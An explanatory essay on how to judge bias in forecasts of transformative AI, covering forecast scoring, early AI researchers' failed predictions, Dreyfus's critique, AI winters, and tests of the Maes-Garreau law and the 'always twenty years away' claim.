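# Biases in forecasts of transformative AI, and what past forecasting errors teach

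## What is a biased forecast, and how can one be recognised?

Researchers have forecast the arrival of machines with human-level intelligence since the 1950s, with answers ranging from a few years to never. Many of the dates they named have passed, so anyone can check those forecasts. A forecast is *too fast* if its date is earlier than AI's actual arrival, and *too slow* if its date is later. A *bias* is a tendency for the errors of many forecasts to go in the same direction, and readers of today's forecasts might reasonably want to correct for it. But a wrong date by itself is weak evidence of bias. Judging bias also requires knowing what the forecaster meant by AI, how sure they were, and how many separate chances they had to be wrong.

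### What the forecasts are about

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky defined the term for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016). He wanted a more inclusive term than "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks.

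Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), reported that most people who encountered the term's definition had a much smaller change in mind, similar to the "fourth industrial revolution" that business writers discuss. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Even AI surveillance that permanently strengthened authoritarian governments would fall far short of the definition, according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will change a great deal can therefore still be wrong about transformative AI.

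Surveys need more testable definitions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They defined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also asked about *full automation of labour* (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation. Respondents' forecasts for the two milestones were about seventy years apart, even though the milestones sound nearly the same.

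The label HLMI has also changed meaning. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), coined it for an earlier survey, where it meant a machine that could do "most human professions" as well as a typical person. They later admitted that they perhaps should have defined "most". In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which excludes plumbing and surgery. Comparing "HLMI forecasts" from these three sources therefore means comparing answers to three different questions.

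### Why one date is not enough

A *timeline* is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive, and its best form is a probability distribution over years. Grace and colleagues built theirs from small pieces. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability (say, 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090). The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski, in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), points out. The averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A headline that researchers expect HLMI in 2047 would be accurate in a way, but it would leave out the one chance in ten that they put on the next four years. (The 2023 round is no longer the latest: AI Impacts, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has reported on a 2024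 round.)

A single date is most misleading when the distribution is lopsided. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* who is well known for his short timelines. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo published his distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His *mode*, the most likely single year, was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His *median*, the date with even odds on either side, was 2030. The middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Quoting either 2028 or 2030 as his forecast would leave out the one in ten chance he gave to such AI arriving after 2050.

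Newspapers have confused a forecast's modal (most likely) year with its median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, complained that several newspapers had compared its old modal year, 2027, with newer median estimates and reported the difference as a delay. Kokotajlo's median had moved back, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the mismatched comparison made the delay look about a year longer.

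Some people who argue about AI timelines may be making compatible claims. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that ten or twenty years is more likely. Ord observes that both claims can be true of the same probability distribution. Both are true of his own, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of three to a hundred years.

### Bias, scatter and luck

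Suppose three builders each forecast when five projects will finish. Ruth's projects all finish later than she forecast, by one, two, two, two and three months. Two of Omar's finish late, by two and four months, and the other three finish early, by one, two and three months. Ines's first four finish within a month of her forecasts, with no tendency to be early or late. Then a flood closes her fifth site, and that project finishes ten months late.

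Ruth has a bias because her forecasts are always too early by a similar amount, and she could improve the next one by adding two months. Omar's typical error is a little larger, but his errors are *scatter*. They cancel out, so shifting his forecasts in one direction wouldn't help him.

Ines's projects finished an average of two months later than she forecast, the same as Ruth's, but all of her error comes from the flood. Five projects are too few to tell whether she is biased or was unlucky. If floods like that are very rare, she was unlucky, and adding two months to her future forecasts would make them worse. If the river floods every few years and she never allowed for it, she has a bias that didn't show in the four dry projects.

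### Scoring a probability

When a forecast gives a date, its error can be found by subtracting that date from the actual one. Probabilities need a different method, which is easiest to see with weather forecasts. Suppose Vera and Tom each give a chance of rain for each of five days, and it rains on three of them.

| Day | Rain? | Vera | Squared gap | Tom | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
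| Tuesday | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Wednesday | No | 60% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Thursday | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Friday | No | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | | 0.022 |

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Vera said 60% on each of five days and it rained on three of them, so her calibration is perfect, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which day to carry an umbrella. Tom's calibration is hard to judge from one week. To check his 90% forecasts properly, we would need a hundred of them, and it should have rained on about ninety of those days.

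The *Brier score* captures more of what separates them. Count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Vera's score is only slightly better than 0.25, while Tom's is much better.

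Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to announce what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* but announces *q*. Her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so she does best by announcing *p*. If the penalty were the gap itself, without the square, a forecaster who believed 60% would do best by announcing 100%.

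Squaring also removes the sign of each error, so the score doesn't show the direction of a bias. A forecaster who gives too much probability to things that fail to happen can earn the same poor score as one who gives too little to things that do. Comparing the sum of the stated probabilities with the number of events that happened shows the direction. Tom's probabilities add up to 2.9 rainy days, and it rained on three. A forecaster who said 20% every day would have predicted only one. Similarly, someone who repeatedly gives low odds to AI capabilities that then arrive on time is underestimating the pace of progress.

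### Outside view, inside view and superforecasters

The two broad ways to estimate a probability are to look at how similar past cases turned out (the *outside view*) and to reason from the details of the case at hand (the *inside view*). Nuño Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of someone thinking of founding a start-up. For the outside view, they could use the success rate of start-ups, of all new businesses, or of companies their friends have started. For the inside view, they would break the path to success into steps and estimate the probability of each.

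Those success rates will differ, so a forecaster taking the outside view still has to choose which past cases count as similar. With AI, that choice can determine the forecast. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil noticed exponential growth in transistor counts, disk sizes and network capacity, grouped AI with them, and concluded that AI would grow exponentially too. A sceptic also taking the outside view could group AI with earlier promises of thinking machines and conclude that it will disappoint as they did.

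*Superforecasters* are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made them famous, and his approach relies heavily on past frequencies and trends. How far their skill extends is an open question. Sempere quotes Tetlock's 2015 judgement that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. Sempere contrasts this with a 2023 study in which experts forecast slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead and achieved a Brier score of 0.07. That is a good score, but slow-moving features are probably the easiest to forecast, and few people would count AI among them.

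Sempere also suspects that some habits that improve forecasts over months could make them worse over decades. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for a question that closes next spring but may be bad advice for one about 2050. The forecast also depends on which good forecasters one asks. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its tournament on existential risk.

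### Why AI forecasts are hard to score

Many forecasts are too vague to check as written. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, and assigned a single date to each of the 95 that said when AI would arrive. Some needed no interpretation, such as Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass for human) by 2029. Another author predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and readers have to work out from the paper what would count as one. Armstrong and Sotala accept that forecasters may disagree with how someone else turns their words into a checkable prediction. Some of the error in any such database may therefore come from the people who interpreted the forecasts.

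More precise wording also has a drawback. When Ord defined transformative AI loosely, by examples such as AI that could take over the world or that doubles the pace of technological progress, a commenter objected that people would argue for years about whether it had arrived. Ord replied that a sharp definition, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, makes the forecast depend on the last 1%, which might stay human for legal reasons that nobody cares about. That is a fair defence for someone making plans, but the commenter is right about scoring old forecasts, because that requires being able to date the event.

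Other forecasts are clear enough but not yet due. In 1973 the computer scientist Donald Michie published a survey asking experts when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. The most common answer was "More than 50 years", which nobody could check until 2023. In *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expected those experts to be proved right but noted that they had committed themselves to little, since their answer could mean several decades or thousands of years.

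The wait also skews the record of failed forecasts. A forecast of human-level AI by 1990 had failed by 1991, while a forecast of 2090 may be far too late, but no one can show that until the AI arrives. Until then, every forecast of an arrival date that has visibly failed will have been too early, whichever way forecasters are actually biased. To find forecasts that were too late, researchers have to look at smaller milestones that machines have already passed.

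Luck can also distort track records. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects such events to happen one time in ten, so a single occurrence doesn't refute the forecast. Luck can even make the better forecaster look worse. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great pandemic in any year, or one every fifty years on average. Until a pandemic comes, a forecaster who says 2% every year has a slightly worse record than one who says 0%. If the first pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, the squared differences between forecast and outcome add up to 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1.00 for the one who said 0%, so the better forecaster is only barely ahead.

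Bias is easier to recognise across many forecasts than in a single one. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated events, about two should happen. If eight happen, the forecaster's probabilities were very likely too low, because the chance of eight or more happening would be only about one in 2,400 if they were right.

That reasoning depends on the questions being unrelated, and questions about AI seldom are. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test problems on which developers score AI systems, a 10% chance of being solved within the year. One better training method could allow AI systems to solve all ten. If the benchmarks were independent, the chance of all ten being solved would be one in ten billion; if they were always solved together, it would be one in ten. Real cases lie somewhere between, so ten misses may be little more evidence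 of bias than one.

A single event cannot show whether forecasters are generally biased, even if many people forecast it. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. By MIRI's account, one named the right year, 1997, while 13 guessed too early and 29 guessed too late or said never. Most expected slower progress than occurred, but all 43 were guessing about the same event.

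Something similar happened to the AI Futures Project in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. One unlikely result doesn't refute a model, and METR's estimate was uncertain enough that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would have been unsurprising. The group still concluded that its model had gone wrong somewhere. They all now thought that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff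 would probably arrive in 2027, whereas the most bullish of them had earlier given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If the group had answered ten questions in August about the speed of AI research, METR's report alone could have shown all ten answers to be too slow.

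## What did the first AI researchers predict?

Artificial intelligence became a research field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Over the next fifteen years, several leading figures predicted when machines would reach particular abilities. All of those dates have passed, and most of the predictions were far too early. People who say that AI researchers have always promised too much usually have these forecasts in mind. But two of the most famous quotations are weaker evidence of overpromising than they seem, and many researchers of the time were more cautious.

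### The forecasts

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk, prepared with Allen Newell, at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, another would discover and prove an important new theorem, another would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Simon and Newell also expected machines to handle the whole range of human problems in a "visible future", but they gave no date. The chess prediction, which is the easiest to score, took forty years instead of ten. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

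The mathematician I. J. Good went further and expected machines that would design better machines, causing an "explosion" of progress. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, found four by Good. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, was more likely than not to arrive before the end of the century. By 1970 his date was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

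The four answers aren't strictly comparable, because a useful artificial brain is a lower bar than an ultraintelligent machine. Still, Good pushed his central date back by sixteen years in the eight years between his 1962 and 1970 forecasts. To his credit, he gave ranges, which few of the others did, but even the latest range ended in 2004.

In 1962, Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million or so of those years involved humans. Once the lizard-level machine existed, one equal to a baby could probably be built at many times the expense, and one equal to a baby Newton for only slightly more. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a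 factor of ten.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. They had not done so by the time he died in 2016, so the forecast was too early, though he had hedged it with "may". In 1967 he wrote more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

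Shorter-term forecasts were no more accurate. Dreyfus (1965) collected several of them for the research institute RAND in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The table lists them alongside the longer-term ones.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Computer chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Erwin Reifler | 1957 | Device that reads a whole page at a glance | 1959 | Still missing in 1965 |
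| Yehoshua Bar-Hillel | 1959 | Reliable, versatile print reader | 1964 | Still missing in 1965 |
| Herbert Gelernter | 1960 | Machine proofs of interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | Still missing in 1965 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | Did not happen by then |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Did not happen by then |

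Bar-Hillel, who liked to collect other people's failed predictions, quoted one by Reifler right before giving his own estimate. He meant his figure of five years as a cautious one.

### Why they expected it so soon

The optimists had some evidence. By 1957 one program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another found proofs in logic, and a third played a fair game of checkers. But Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few", according to the extracts from his talk in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

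A few examples seemed like enough because of what researchers believed about chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. They expected to find a few general principles behind all intelligent behaviour. If those principles existed, chess was as good a place as any to look for them, and the results would apply to everything else. Deep Blue is good evidence against this view, since it beat the world champion but could only play chess.

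A second mistake was to assume that researchers could build up a simple working program, bit by bit, into a useful thinking machine. In 1982 a writer in *Fortune* magazine described this as the "first-step fallacy". A method that works on a small problem can become useless on a larger one. A chess position, for example, offers roughly thirty legal moves, so a program that looks two moves ahead, one for each player, must consider about 900 positions. At four moves it must consider about 810,000, and at six more than 700 million. Researchers called this growth the "combinatorial explosion". In checkers, the rules force captures and pieces block one another, so a program could follow some lines as far as twenty moves. Success at checkers was therefore poor evidence that programs would succeed at chess.

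Researchers also misjudged which problems were hard. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, observed that a chess amateur can see how deep a grandmaster's play is, but everyone has practised walking around a room and picking things up all their waking life, and so takes these skills for simple. He called going down to the tobacconist and back a "much harder" task than the Apollo computer's task of getting to the Moon and back. A few equations describe the spacecraft's world, but on the way to the tobacconist the stairs may be blocked or the door locked, and a programmer cannot list everything that might go wrong.

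The optimists had also just seen some sceptics turn out to be wrong. Gelernter had built a program that proved theorems in school geometry. When he made his forecast about number theory in 1960, he pointed out that the dominant opinion three years earlier had been that no such program would exist by 1960. He was wrong to treat the sceptics' mistake as support for his own forecast, though it was a natural inference.

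### Two famous quotations

Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". People rarely quote the surrounding passage, which is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should specialise where its relative strength is greatest, even if one party is better at everything. Simon expected people to keep the jobs where machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

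This defence applies to Simon's economic forecast, since comparative advantage explains why people would still have jobs even if machines could do all of them. It doesn't change his technical forecast. Read literally, that forecast is close to full automation of labour, which also concerns what machines could do rather than what employers choose, and Simon's date of 1980 for it was far too early. The context does rule out the popular reading, in which Simon expected human work to disappear.

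The other quotation is much less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this wishful and suggested fifteen years instead.

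Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also made plain errors. He spelled the robot's name "Shaky", called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the machine could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth, though according to a later historian it could barely manage a straight corridor.

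Muehlhauser could not establish what Minsky expected in 1970. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so dates from 1981. The *Life* quotation shouldn't count as evidence, but Minsky's 1967 statement should, because he published it himself. It also predicted faster progress than occurred.

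### What their colleagues thought

Not everyone agreed with Simon and Minsky. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce of Bell Labs described the limits of existing programs, and McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky then offered a bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. (A 2015 smartphone is nearly three million times faster than a 704.) Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

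Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, attended the Dartmouth workshop and was at least as eminent as Simon or Minsky. On the same panel, he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines getting smarter than people was "a long way in the future".

The best evidence of what less famous researchers expected is a survey that Michie reported in 1973. In 1972 he polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The first group had turned out to be wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, so a majority expected such computers too soon. But few people would call a forecast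 of 2022 wild, and Michie himself wrote that nobody had an objective basis for such predictions.

These answers look unremarkable beside later ones. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, calculated a median of fifty years, while almost all surveys since had given thirty to forty. The comparison is rough, because respondents seem to have had only five options, and some who would have said thirty-five may have chosen fifty. Grace also notes that 63 people answered this question, whereas a later collection of published predictions has only eleven others from before 1980, and she thinks public statements tend to predict earlier dates than people privately expect. However, the survey came sixteen years after Dartmouth, when researchers had already seen plenty of disappointments, so it doesn't show what the same people would have said in 1960.

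### Dreyfus and the alchemists

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had collected the early forecasts, was their most substantial critic. He argued in 1965 that AI research had repeatedly achieved dramatic early success and then run into unexpected difficulty, citing four areas as evidence.

In nine years, chess programs had moved from a small board to a full one but still played badly, and Newell and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. In problem solving, Gelernter's program had produced a proof that Dreyfus traced to Pappus, in about 300 AD, although a leading scientist had praised the program for finding a proof that mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good translations. Pattern recognition programs still needed people to specify which features to look for.

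Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. He noticed that a chess player in one of Simon's own studies began by remarking that a rook was undefended, without having checked every piece in turn. Something about the whole board drew the player's attention to the rook before he began working through possible moves one by one, which Dreyfus called "counting out". Dreyfus argued that computers could only count out, while people also have a background awareness of things they aren't attending to, an ability to tell what is essential in a problem, and a tolerance for ambiguity. Programs had succeeded on problems where none of these abilities mattered, and researchers had wrongly concluded that the remaining problems were of the same kind. Dreyfus compared these researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon, and to alchemists who had extracted quicksilver from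 what looked like dirt and so expected to make gold.

Dreyfus's critique holds up well as a diagnosis of the programs of the 1960s. In 1966 an advisory committee found no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for the work. By 1973 Michie, who was not hostile to AI, called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects", because the projects had assumed that a machine need not understand the subject. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, but after reading the original critique he judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

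Dreyfus went wrong when he generalized from existing programs to all digital computers. He concluded that serious progress on ordinary language, varied patterns and games like chess would have to wait for an entirely different kind of machine, for which the human brain was the only prototype. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think that none could work. Papert was right about that, since Deep Blue was a digital computer and today's neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, also run on digital computers. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, noted that such networks outperformed people in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving, where AI has since made great advances.

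Muehlhauser partly excuses Dreyfus on the grounds that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of his day. If Dreyfus had said so consistently, he would have made a very good forecast. As written, his conclusion underestimated the pace of progress.

In 1965, it would have been hard to know whom to believe. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop had predicted that ten people would make significant progress in one summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available, yet it was wildly wrong. Dreyfus, an outsider who antagonised the people he wanted to persuade, was closer to the truth. Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed Simon and Minsky after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have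 sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. This is encouraging, though he made the guess knowing how things turned out.

### Retreat, boom and winter

By the early 1970s most researchers had lowered their expectations. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, and his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), included a section titled "Past Disappointments". The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The US defence research agency DARPA also cut its funding. Historians disagree about how bad this period was. Some call it the first *AI winter*, a time when funding and interest fall sharply, while Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, describes 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes".

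The boom rested on *expert systems*, programs that apply the rules a human specialist uses in one narrow job. The best known, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. People exaggerated a lot, but mostly about what these products would do for business. Japan's "Fifth Generation" project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, was more ambitious.

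*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the field's 1984 conference about what might go wrong. Drew McDermott of Yale opened with a worst case for the next five years, which he called an "AI Winter". The Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme, the Fifth Generation and every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He didn't think even a milder version was very likely. Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled that ten years earlier he had told a doubtful colleague that within ten years he could do what he had promised. He said he still hadn't done it.

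Other panellists were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but thought government funding would probably increase. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had worked on expert systems, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon the technology, since they would still have something useful.

Drew McDermott's milder version is roughly what followed. According to the overview *AI winter*, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, Strategic Computing cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and the Fifth Generation quietly dropped its original goals in the 1990s. So the researchers who worried most about exaggerated expectations still gave the downturn too little probability. (The same overview has Minsky issuing the warning alongside Schank, but the transcript does not list him as a panellist.)

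### Did the overconfidence end in 1973?

Muehlhauser concludes that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards treated human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. Much of the evidence supports this. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from human thought. In 1977 McCarthy said that progress needed conceptual breakthroughs, which might take five to 500 years. Muehlhauser examined a collection of published predictions with only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computing power to an estimate of what the brain has, and none had much to do with expert systems.

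The change took more than a single year. Michie wrote in 1973 that primitive working models of a complete thinking system seemed "not very far off". In 1974 Firschein and the same colleagues wrote an article for IEEE Spectrum titled "Intelligent machines are on the way", though an editor may have chosen the title. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 as a place of "explosive growth", where the problems came to look harder only over the next few years. Schank's ten-year promise dates from the same time, though it was about his own research and perhaps not general intelligence.

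A shortage of published forecasts is also weak evidence about what people believed. Muehlhauser found several forecasts missing from the collection, and he knows of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005. If many researchers in the 1980s privately expected human-level AI by 2000, there may be no record of it.

Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of when human-level machines might arrive. He counts only five such forecasts by the field's first scientists before 1971, and these were not independent. When Minsky predicted in 1961 that machines might surpass people within a lifetime, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed with him. The famous early failures may therefore be closer to one shared mistake than to five separate ones.

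## Do forecasters place AI at a convenient distance?

Critics often claim that forecasters predict AI will arrive at a time that suits them. In one version, people expect AI just before they would otherwise die. In another, they always predict it about twenty years away, close enough to attract interest but too far off for anyone to check soon. If either claim were true, forecasts would be better evidence of what suits the forecaster than of when AI will arrive.

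The main evidence on both claims is Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study, which counts against the first and weakly supports the second. The study's best-known finding, that experts and laypeople make the same forecasts, turned out to come from a misread spreadsheet column.

### How the study worked

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected the study's 257 predictions for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). The category was broad enough to include an argument that computers can't think because they lack bodies. Only 95 of the predictions gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI.

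To assign a single year to each of these forecasts, Armstrong used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or, for a survey, the median expert's answer. He did not adjust the dates of forecasts about AI slightly below human level or about superintelligence, because there were roughly as many of one kind as of the other. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date.

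These rules affect the results. If "within forty years" is treated as a range and replaced by its midpoint, it becomes a forecast of twenty years, while "in about forty years" stays at forty. The research group AI Impacts later cleaned the data and, as it explains in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, instead recorded the year from which each person implied that AI was more likely than not. The median was 2037 on this reading and 2030 on Armstrong's.

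### Do people expect AI just before they die?

The idea goes back to Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds onto computers. For a 1993 talk, she looked for everyone who had publicly predicted when this would be possible and compared each date with the forecaster's seventieth birthday. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope in predictions about other technologies.

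Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the term *Maes-Garreau law* in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). His version was that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. People often have a stricter version in mind, in which the predicted date comes just before the predictor's death.

The original evidence for the law is thin. Maes did not keep her data. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity, the point at which AI surpasses people and the future becomes impossible to imagine. Half the forecasters expected to see it, but only on the assumption that they would live to 100.

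Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter version on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. In an earlier, smaller check, reported in Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Sotala assumed that people live to 80, counted each person once, and found that 6 of 37 predictions (16%) fell in the same range.

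These shares are low, but some forecasts will land near the forecaster's death by chance, and neither analysis includes an estimate of how many. Sotala's 37 results bunch a little. Thirteen fall between twelve years before the expected death and three years after it, while the rest range from 41 years before to 184 years after. However, people aged about fifty who all said "thirty years" would produce the same bunching without thinking about their own deaths.

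Comparing forecasters of different ages is a better test. If people predicted that AI would arrive just in time to save them from dying, a 30-year-old would put it about fifty years away and a 70-year-old about ten. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time would then be close to −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is almost no relationship.

Kelly's looser version, that people predict AI will arrive within their own lifetimes, also fails. Of the 65 predictions Sotala could check, 31 placed AI's arrival before the predictor's expected death and 34 did not.

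The law may still hold for the technologies Maes asked about. In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts points out that copying a mind onto a computer could save the forecaster's life fairly directly, whereas human-level AI could not. It is plausible that the law holds for such technologies, but the strongest evidence is data that Maes collected and didn't keep. The law's failure for human-level AI is some evidence against wishful thinking in general, though it tests only the wish that the technology will arrive within the forecaster's lifetime.

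### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. This was the most common range, but nearly two thirds of the forecasts fell outside it, so it is an exaggeration to say that forecasters always place AI at this distance.

The usual explanation for a cluster of forecasts at twenty years is that a forecaster who picks that distance gets credit for working on something relevant, and nobody can show during their current career that they were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala described their figures as weak evidence that experts prefer this range. The motive is a guess that goes beyond that evidence, and the cluster could have other causes. For example, the midpoint rule could turn some longer forecasts into forecasts of about twenty years.

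Forecasters may instead have agreed on a date rather than a distance. A commenter suggested this in the online discussion *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), having noticed that many recent forecasts seemed to cluster around 2040. Armstrong replied that forecasters rarely cited each other, and the commenter answered that they could still have read each other's work. The data could hardly distinguish between the two explanations, because most of the forecasts dated from the previous decade or two. Forecasts made over a longer period can, because the predicted wait would shrink each year if forecasters kept saying 2040 but stay the same if they kept saying "twenty years".

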